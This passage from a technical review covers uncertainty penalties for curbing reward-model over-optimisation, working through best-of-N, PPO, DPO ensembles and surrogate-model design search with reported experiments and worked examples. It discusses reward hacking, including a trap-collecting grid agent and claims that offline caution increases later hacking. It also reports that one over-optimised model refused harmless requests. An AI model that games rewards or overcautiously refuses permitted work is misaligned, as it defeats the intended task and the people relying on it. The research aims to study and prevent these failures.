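The guarantee for the ideal distribution follows the same three steps as the one for the LCB choice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under any distribution π is at most ε√C(π). So:

1. The average proxy score of the target q is at most ε√C(q) below its average true score.
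2. Since π has the highest penalised value, the average proxy score of q is at most β(C(q) − C(π))/2 above that of π.
3. The average true score of π is at most ε√C(π) below its average proxy score, and ε√C(π) is never more than βC(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

When these are added, C(π) cancels, and the regret is at most

ε√C(q) + βC(q)/2 + ε²/(2β).

The LCB bound likewise depends on the uncertainty of the best option, not of the chosen one. Setting β = ε/√C(q) gives a bound of 2ε√C(q), which matches the unavoidable regret up to a constant. In Wahi's example, a target that always returns c has C = 1/0.16 = 6.25, so the formula gives β = 0.05. The bound is then 0.63 and the actual regret is 0.15.

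For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every large enough N. The true score may still fall as N grows, but not below the level the bound sets. However, nobody knows ε or C for a real prompt, so β needs tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). The true score was whether the answer was correct. They generated 20,000 answers per question, resampled from these, and used four reward models. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over an unselected answer from Phi-3-Mini, first for their method and then for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

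| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Huang and colleagues' method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, by up to 6.7, and its largest loss was 0.9. But the error margins were about 4 to 6 on MMLU and MATH, and they note that many of the differences aren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they report the best β for each case but use a single very large N for best-of-N. With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection on two of the three tasks, so a smaller N would have helped there.

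They suspect that right-or-wrong scoring hides the method's advantage. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the ideal selection multiplies the probability of every correct answer by five. The average and largest multipliers are then equal, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. The advantage should appear when the true score has more levels, for example when a grader marks the proof as well as the final answer.

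### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues object that a limit on the whole distribution is too conservative, because it treats all rare answers alike, whether or not the reward model overrates them. Their caution penalty gives each answer its own σ, which is the error a small network makes in predicting the reward model's internal features. They tested it with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and N from 1 to 512. They again used correctness as the true score.

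They trained the network on answers to GSM8K training questions and used it on three test sets: GSM8K test questions, 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and BIG-Bench Hard, whose difficult reasoning tasks are mostly unlike school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
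| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On all three tasks, adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 and reduced the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with N, but in their table, accuracy at N = 512 is 1.5 points below its peak. They also report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which match the relative increases from 79.3 to 82.6 and from 71.5 to 82.6. The second gain compares the best result with the penalty to the final result without it. With both results taken at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

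The most surprising results are in the middle column, where choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model beat the combination on both harder tasks and came within a point of it on GSM8K at N = 512. So the penalty is a useful score for correctness in its own right, as well as a correction for the reward model's overestimates, perhaps because correct answers from this model tend to be typical ones that follow the required format. Yu and colleagues instead argue that the reward model responds mostly to superficial features on problems much harder than its training data, so giving its score any weight does harm.

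The best penalty weight supports the same conclusion. After rescaling the reward and the penalty to unit variance, they varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. If the two weights add up to one, as those endpoints suggest, a weight of 0.8 is equivalent to multiplying the rescaled error by 4, so familiarity counts for more than the reward.

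Yu and colleagues also tried a network that learned to predict random features instead of the reward model's own. With this network, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. An answer therefore has to be unusual in ways that the reward model represents, not just novel in general.

The results come from one small answering model and mostly one reward model, with three resampled runs. Yu and colleagues compare caution only with using that reward model alone. They don't test ensembles, which they consider too computationally demanding to be practical, so the experiments don't show whether caution beats the average of several reward models.

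### What the caution theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution can beat best-of-N in a setting they call a simplified abstraction. Each answer is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of these numbers. The two agree exactly on a small set of familiar directions, which contain everything that affects the true reward. All of the proxy's error comes from the remaining directions. They assume that the small network predicts well in the familiar directions and badly elsewhere. The proof covers linear and two-layer networks under idealised training.

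According to the theorem, under these and some further conditions, the advantage of caution over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(ln N), and the regret of caution becomes negligible relative to the best available true reward as N grows.

A version with only two directions shows why. Let each answer have a true score q and an error z, both independent standard normal variables, so that its proxy score is q + z. Suppose the network's error is exactly z², so that caution picks the largest q + z − λz². Whatever z is, z − λz² can't exceed 1/(4λ). Comparing the chosen answer with the truly best one, whose error is z*, gives

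regret ≤ 1/(4λ) − z* + λz*².

The best answer is the one with the highest q, so its error is still an ordinary draw, with mean 0 and mean square 1. The expected regret is therefore at most λ + 1/(4λ) for any number of candidates, which is 1 at λ = 1/2. The expected regret of best-of-N is about 0.29 times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so it keeps growing with N. It is about 0.9 at N = 512 and 1.4 at N = 1 million.

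The example also shows two limits of the theorem. First, the theorem shows that caution can find better answers than best-of-N, but it doesn't describe the fall in accuracy that the experiments were about, because best-of-N doesn't over-optimise in this setting. Its expected true score keeps rising with N, from 2.2 at N = 512 to 3.4 at a million, because the errors are normal and independent of quality.

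The other limit is that the penalty also falls on harmless novelty, such as an unusual format. If there are 100 unfamiliar directions and only one affects the proxy score, the penalty applies to all 100, and the same argument only guarantees an expected regret of at most 10, even at the best λ. If the proxy is wrong in a familiar direction, such as by overrating ordinary long answers, the penalty doesn't account for the error.

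### Penalising disagreement between raters

The studies described so far use σ for uncertainty about a score. In DARC, Zou and colleagues mainly use σ for disagreement between people, which they measure from several ratings or an automatic substitute. Their main rule picks the answer with the highest entropic value, so its results aren't a direct test of μ − kσ.

Zou and colleagues report that DARC reduced disagreement and the frequency of very poor results on alignment benchmarks while keeping average quality competitive. On prompts with high disagreement, people gave DARC's answers a higher average rating than the baseline's, with a smaller spread. The main conclusions held when comparisons against the baseline answer replaced the ratings.

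The higher average is the more informative of these findings, because a rule that selects for low spread will lower the spread if the evaluation uses the same scores, even when the answers are no better. It will also raise any measure that subtracts spread from quality, since it selects for high values of that measure. Evaluating the answers with an independent set of ratings avoids this problem.

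Selecting by a lower confidence bound can also help most on prompts with high disagreement, because the candidates differ little in σ where people broadly agree. A gain measured only on those prompts is therefore likely to be larger than the gain over all prompts.

### Fewer candidates or softer selection

A developer with a single reward model and no σ can still limit over-optimisation by using a smaller N or by softening the selection, as soft best-of-N does. Both must be tuned so that optimisation stops before the true score falls. Zou and colleagues describe HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) as a method for this tuning. Yu and colleagues say that the approach improved only a little on best-of-N. They suggest that best-of-N already stays close to the original model in KL divergence, which grows only as ln N, so limiting it further changes little.

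Wahi's five outputs allow an exact comparison of the rules. The first column of results gives each rule's average true reward at its best setting, and the second gives the same average when the setting is ten times too greedy (ten times as many candidates, or a tenth of the temperature, β or k). The two random rules have unlimited candidates. The LCB rule has 64 and uses the standard deviations assumed in the tuning example.

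| Rule | Best setting | Best result | Ten times too greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Soft best-of-N | Temperature 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.075 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| LCB rule | k = 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Without selection, an answer averages 0.31. The first three rules can't reach 0.90 because they use only the scores, which are higher for d and e than for c. To choose c often, they must also accept some of the overrated outputs. The LCB rule can reject d and e and still always choose c when it is available, but only because the example assigns a larger σ to the overrated outputs.

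### How much the penalty adds

In the experiments that include a plain ensemble average, averaging accounts for most of the gain. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label comparisons, averaging raised the win rate 7.7 to 22.3 percentage points above 50%, depending on the size of the reward models, and the variance penalty added another 0.4 to 3.6 points. Penalties also made little difference in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Afrin and Shihab. Yang and colleagues' result is more favourable to the penalty. Their σ came from each member's own posterior instead of the disagreement between members, which may be why it added something beyond averaging, although their results don't establish the reason.

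A penalty helps more when there is only one reward model and nobody has tuned N. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. When each rule used its own best N, the gains were only 3.3, 0.8 and 1.2 points, and the last two are within the margins of error. Choosing a smaller N would therefore have given much of the same benefit. But that requires labelled answers, and the best N may differ from prompt to prompt, so protection against a badly chosen N is useful. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of benefit at N = 8,192, most consistently for the two smaller reward models.

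The evidence is also split between two kinds of test. Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compare penalties with the plain average, but they treat a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues check answers exactly, but they apply their methods to one reward model at a time, so they have no ensemble average to compare with. Afrin and Shihab include an ensemble average and check answers exactly, but the penalty gained only one correct answer in 120 questions, which is too small a difference to show whether it helps. A developer who already has an ensemble should therefore start with its average and add a penalty only if it chooses better answers on labelled prompts from the task.

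## Penalising uncertainty during training and design search

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the model happens to write. Training changes what the model writes, and a design search can propose designs that nobody has tried. For example, Wahi's output e has the highest proxy score but a true reward of only 0.10. A set of 64 samples includes it about 27% of the time, but training that rewards it can make the model give it almost every time.

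### Options that the optimiser makes for itself

An optimiser that makes its own options needs a more reliable σ than a rule that picks from a list. Suppose σ̂(x) is the estimated standard deviation and σ(x) is the correct one. Compared with t(x) − kσ(x), the penalised score μ(x) − kσ̂(x) is too high by

[μ(x) − t(x)] + k[σ(x) − σ̂(x)].

Maximising the penalised score favours options whose estimated mean is too high and whose estimated uncertainty is too low. A short list may contain no option with both errors, but training and search can keep trying new options until they find one.

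The estimates can also become outdated. Developers often train a reward model once, on answers from the starting model, and keep using it while the answering model changes. The reward model's errors can then grow, and the penalty helps only if σ grows with them. An ensemble's σ may stay small if its members share those errors.

### Where the penalty enters the reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and a small update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from the starting model, π₀. If they use the LCB score as well, the reward for an answer y from the current model π is

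μ(y) − kσ(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers drawn from π, so the last term subtracts β times the divergence on average. An answer that is ten times as likely under π as under π₀ loses 2.3β.

The policy that maximises the average of this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp([μ(y) − kσ(y)]/β).

This follows from the identity behind the entropic value, with the signs reversed. The uncertainty penalty multiplies an answer's weight by exp(−kσ/β), so the same k has a stronger effect when β is small.

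The next table applies the formula to Wahi's five outputs, using the standard deviations from the tuning example. It gives the average true reward of the best policy. In the last column, a shared error has reduced σ for output e from 0.60 to 0.05.

| β | KL penalty only | KL penalty and k = 1 | The same, with σ too small for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
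| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

On its own, a KL penalty must be strong enough to suppress the overrated outputs, and it then also suppresses the best output, c. With an accurate σ, the developer can weaken the KL penalty and get better answers. But a wrong σ on one output that the starting model writes once in 200 answers is enough to undo this gain. At β = 0.05, that output makes up 92% of the trained model's answers. The KL penalty is therefore still needed to limit the damage from errors that σ does not reflect.

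The bound on the cost of the LCB rule also carries over to training. Write A(π) for a policy's average mean score minus its KL penalty, and S(π) for its average σ. If π_g maximises A and π_l maximises A − kS, the same two-line argument gives

0 ≤ A(π_g) − A(π_l) ≤ k[S(π_g) − S(π_l)].

In the example with β = 0.1 and an accurate σ, the penalty lowers A by 0.04, and the bound is 0.12. As before, if the penalised value reached is ε below the best, the bound increases by at most ε.

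### Ensembles in reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues also tried the ensembles from their best-of-N experiments in PPO, with 3,000 training steps in most runs.

Without a KL penalty, the variance penalty and the lowest-score rule reduced over-optimisation and reached higher final true scores than the other methods, but neither completely stopped the true score from declining. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model with noisy labels needed β = 0.2, and its final score was much lower. As in the first two columns of the table above, an uncertainty penalty allowed a weaker KL penalty.

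It is fairer to compare the cautious rules with the plain ensemble average. With noisy labels, the average did best at β = 0.1 and the cautious rules at 0.01, so the average also benefited from more protection against drift. The main comparison used three training runs per method, but most of the others used one.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble's members disagreed during training. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled when the model trained on the plain average. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times under the plain average, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with a multiplier of 0.1. The variance therefore changed as the answers changed. The small increase under the penalty is weaker evidence that the answers improved than the gold scores are, because the penalty acts on the variance directly.

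Coste and colleagues kept the reward models fixed throughout, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers regularly retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback.

### One worst case for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each answer separately is too cautious. In their last-layer estimate of σ, the uncertainty comes from the weights w in the score w·e(y). A per-answer penalty assumes the worst weights for each answer, even if those for one answer contradict those for another. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole.

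If ē is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, the lowest plausible average score is

ŵ·ē − b√(ēᵀM⁻¹ē),

where ŵ is the estimated set of weights, and M and b are as in their formula for σ. The per-answer method subtracts the average of b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) instead. That amount is always at least as large, because the length of an average vector can't exceed the average length of the vectors.

Suppose half of a policy's answers have features (0, 1) and half have (0, −1), and the entry of M for the second feature is 10. Each answer then has a σ of 0.32b, which the per-answer method subtracts. AdvPO subtracts nothing because the two feature vectors cancel, so an error in the second weight that overrates one kind of answer underrates the other by the same amount. But if the features are incomplete, both kinds could be overrated at once, and AdvPO would give less protection than the per-answer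 penalty.

AdvPO also uses a set of acceptable reference answers, such as good answers from annotators. It subtracts their average score from the policy's, so only the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of the reference answers counts as uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two datasets, one of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. They used human labelling as well as GPT-4 to judge the results, because GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

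| Comparison | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against plain PPO | 6.5 | 20 |
| AdvPO against plain PPO | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 10.5 | 16 |
| AdvPO against the per-answer penalty | 11.5 | 37 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 6 | 57 |

The first row is the most direct evidence for subtracting an uncertainty penalty during training, and it favours the penalty on both datasets. AdvPO did better still, but it used reference answers, which the per-answer penalty didn't have. On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO could also use those answers, so they account for much of the gain.

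The per-answer penalty also beat a penalised ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models by 8.5 points on dialogues and 38 on summaries. That comparison doesn't isolate the quality of σ, because the ensemble's mean scores also came from smaller models.

### Letting uncertain answers move less

Instead of lowering the scores of uncertain answers, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, make it more expensive to change their probabilities. In their experiments, the reward for an answer is

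r(y) − βσ(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Treat each answer as a single choice. Training settles when every answer has the same adjusted reward, c, since otherwise it could still gain by making the better-rewarded answers more likely. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp([r(y) − c]/(βσ(y))).

With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 above c becomes 7.4 times as likely if σ is 1, but only 1.6 times as likely if σ is 4. An answer that scores 2 below c falls to 14% of its original probability if σ is 1 and to 61% if σ is 4. Uncertainty therefore protects bad answers as well as restraining good ones, whereas the LCB penalty lowers the probability of uncertain answers in both cases. (Their theorem gives a similar formula with σ² and no c. But c is needed, because adding the same constant to every score shouldn't change the best policy.)

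In a simulation with 1,000 options, they let the variance of the estimates range from 3 to 100. Their method and an ordinary limit on drift had almost the same average return, about 4.64, but the standard deviation was 0.04 with their method and 0.13 with the ordinary limit. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.14. Like the LCB rule, the method helps little when uncertainty is similar across options.

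They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews with at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). They estimated uncertainty from ten scoring layers on one shared, frozen reward model, so the estimate couldn't reflect errors in the shared part. They trained 40 policies with each method, tuned β so that both methods drifted equally far, and scored the results with a larger reward model.

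| Policies | Average judged score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Variance-aware PPO | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Plain PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Banerjee and Gopalan read this as a trade of reward for stability, but the loss of reward looks large. The variance-aware policies gained 0.03 over the starting model, a fifth of the gain from plain PPO. Banerjee and Gopalan also prove, under their assumptions, that their method is less likely than the plain one to do worse than the starting model. The experiment doesn't clearly support this. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, about 39% of variance-aware policies and 27% of plain ones would fall below the starting model's average. The variance-aware method looks better at avoiding very poor results, though, since about 2% of its policies would score below zero, compared with 8% for plain PPO.

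### Overlap between score distributions

A reward model can also learn its own σ from preference labels. The model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) outputs a normal distribution of scores for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the average of the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) over a normal z with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ²(A) + σ²(B). Training lowers the standard deviations when the means agree with a label and raises them when the means contradict it.

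They don't subtract this σ. They measure how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other answers from the same training run, and subtract λ times the average overlap. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

Unlike the LCB penalty, this penalty is smaller for a high-scoring outlier than for an ordinary answer with the same standard deviation, which matters for over-optimisation. Suppose the other answers all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1. If its mean is 4, the overlap is only 0.14, so with the paper's setting of λ = 10 the penalty falls from 10 to 1.4. If the outlier's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, its overlap rises to 0.52 and its penalty to 5.2, so the method does penalise uncertain outliers more than confident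 ones. An answer that the reward model overrates with confidence would benefit from both its high mean and its small overlap.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, using reward models with 8 billion parameters. A language model judged its answers against GPT-4o's. The table shows each run's highest win rate and when the run reached it. Before PPO, the model won 14.6% of comparisons.

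| Reward | Step of the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Average of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline without raising the peak much, and the variance penalty added less than a point to the plain average. The overlap penalty delayed the decline and raised the peak. Sun and colleagues report no error margins for these win rates. They tried several values of λ for their own method but took the ensemble multiplier from earlier work, which gives their method an advantage.

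Their other tests are closer to the LCB rule. Using the same reward model, they replaced the overlap with the learned σ, making the reward μ − λσ, and the trained model did worse. One likely reason is that this σ mostly measures how inconsistent the labels are, not the error in the mean. With λ = 0 the method behaved much like an ordinary reward model, and with λ = 50 training failed to find a stable strategy.

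In the judged examples, over-optimisation made the model trained on the single reward model so cautious that it refused harmless requests, while the one trained with the overlap penalty answered them.

### Ensembles without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the answering model on preferences without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to express the reward as β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when developers compare two answers to the same prompt, so they can adjust π directly until it predicts the preference labels. DPO can over-optimise too, but it produces no separate score from which to subtract kσ.

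*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds caution when the model generates answers. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L separate parts and trains one low-rank adapter on each. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any adapted model gives it, apart from a correction for each adapted model and prompt. This is the same as applying the minimum rule to the adapted models' implied rewards.

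Suppose three members give one answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, and all give another 0.15. The first answer has the higher average, 0.19, but PEPO makes the second 7.5 times as likely because it uses each answer's lowest probability, 0.02 for the first and 0.15 for the second. To sample in these proportions, PEPO can draw answers from the first member and accept each with probability equal to its lowest probability divided by the probability the first member gives it. It then accepts the first answer about 7% of the time and the second always. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree because more answers are rejected. For their large experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time.

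They prove a regret bound for problems with a finite table of prompts and answers. Like the guarantees for fixed data, it depends on how well the data covers a good policy. With n_x prompts, n_a answers per prompt, m comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, the bound is, apart from logarithms, of order

√(C* e^R n_x n_a² / m),

where C* is small when the data includes the answers that the good policy would give.

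The bound is of little use for real language models because n_a, the number of possible complete answers, is very large. Even with 1,000 prompts and 100 answers each, the bound would need well over ten million comparisons to be informative. The theorem would also require 67 ensemble members for 95% confidence. In the experiments, two or three were enough, and with the 7-billion-parameter models more members made the results worse because each had less data. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind PEPO but doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

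With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best version. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off once L was large enough. With each method stopped at its best point, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% with Llama-3-8B and 87.2% with Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other cautious forms of DPO. The margins of error were at most 1.6 points.

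The members still share a pretrained model and any errors that come from it. PEPO also has to run every member to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it only as the last stage of training.

### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The score of an action is

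μ/(1 + λu),

where u combines the disagreement among several estimates of the action's long-term value with the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. Singha prefers division because subtraction can make a score negative or discourage exploration too strongly.

Division only works as a penalty when μ is positive. With λ = 1, an action with μ = −3 and u = 4 scores −0.6, so it beats a better and more certain action with μ = −1 and u = 0, which scores −1. Adding a constant to all the means can also change the choice, which doesn't happen under the LCB rule. Singha proves that the method's updates converge, but the proof assumes a fixed discount, while in practice u changes as the value estimates change.

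The main test is a grid in which an agent can earn 10 for reaching a goal but can also collect 4 from trap squares. On the largest grid, with 100 squares and three traps, the method reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Another table in the paper gives 141 visits without the method and 10 with it for the same grid, also over the last 100 episodes, so the absolute numbers are unclear.

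Fewer trap visits don't show that the agent did the task. Its average reward was 1.23, compared with about 166 for the ordinary agent, and reaching the goal earns 10. Singha attributes the low reward to avoiding the traps. But unless moving reduces the reward, an agent that regularly reached the goal should have earned much more. An agent that stayed away from both the traps and the goal would also make few trap visits, so a useful evaluation would count how often the agent reaches the goal.

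### When caution comes before further training

Developers sometimes train a model offline, on stored data, and then online, with rewards for newly written answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking during online training. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the intended task better. The paper fits a power law to only three settings, too few to establish the form of the relationship or predict the effect elsewhere.

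A coefficient that keeps a policy close to its data restrains reliable and unreliable answers alike, whereas a kσ penalty restrains mainly the unreliable ones, if σ is accurate. The finding is therefore a better argument against assuming that early caution will last than against penalising σ during training.

The formula for the best policy gives a separate reason not to rely on earlier caution. If the online stage drops the uncertainty penalty and measures drift from the original model, its best policy is the same as if the penalty had never existed. If it measures drift from the model that the offline stage produced, the best policy is proportional to

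π₀(y) exp([μ(y) − kσ(y)]/β₁ + μ(y)/β₂),

where β₁ and β₂ are the KL weights of the two stages. The old penalty then counts for less as β₂ gets smaller. This accounts for a loss of protection, though not for an increase in reward hacking.

A developer who continues training should therefore keep the penalty in the reward and regularly retest σ on the model's newest answers. If σ no longer identifies overrated answers, the developer can strengthen the KL penalty or go back to an earlier version of the model, then retrain the reward model with the new labels.

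### Designs from a fitted model

Engineers face the same problem when each test of a design is expensive. They fit a *surrogate model* to past tests and search for the design with the best predicted performance. A search over shapes or dimensions isn't limited to a fixed list of designs, so it can leave the range covered by past tests.

An LCB penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a design has one dimension, x, and its true score is x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5. An engineer has run ten tests at x = −1 and ten at x = 1, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and the averages happen to be exactly right. A straight line through them gives

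μ(x) = x − 0.5 and σ(x) = 0.11√(1 + x²).

With k = 2, the lower confidence bound keeps rising as x grows, because each unit of x adds 1 to the mean and at most 0.22 to the penalty. At x = 10 the bound is 7.3, while the true score is −40. Only a multiplier above 8.9 would stop the search from choosing ever larger values of x. Here σ measures uncertainty about the line's slope and height, assuming the relationship is a line, and tests at only two values of x can't show that it is curved.

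A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate that makes a weaker assumption, that similar designs have similar scores. Far from the tested designs, its mean returns to a prior value and its standard deviation rises to a prior level. With a prior mean of −0.5, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a squared-exponential similarity function with a length scale of 1, the lower bound with k = 2 is −2.5 at x = 10. The bound is highest at x = 1.02, where the true score rounds to 0.50.

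Most of the improvement comes from the better surrogate. Maximising the Gaussian process's mean without a penalty gives x = 1.2 and a true score of 0.48, so the penalty adds only 0.02. It could add more in designs with many dimensions, where large regions lie between the tests. But σ depends on the assumed length scale, and if that is too long, σ will be small even for designs unlike any that the engineer has tested.

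*Conservative objective models*, which Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, do not need a separate σ. During fitting, the method runs a search on the surrogate and lowers the predictions for the designs it finds, relative to those for tested designs. This discourages high predictions in the regions that the optimiser tends to reach. The strength of the correction needs tuning, as k does, and it may not protect against a search that goes further than the one used in fitting.

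The direct remedy for a stale surrogate is to run new tests. In the straight-line example, the engineer could let the search go no further than x = 2 before testing again. The line predicts 1.5 there, with a lower bound of 1.0, but the true score is 0. A typical test result would be about 2.7 standard deviations below the prediction, counting both the model's stated uncertainty and the test noise. One test would therefore provide strong evidence that the line is wrong before the search had moved far enough to do much harm.
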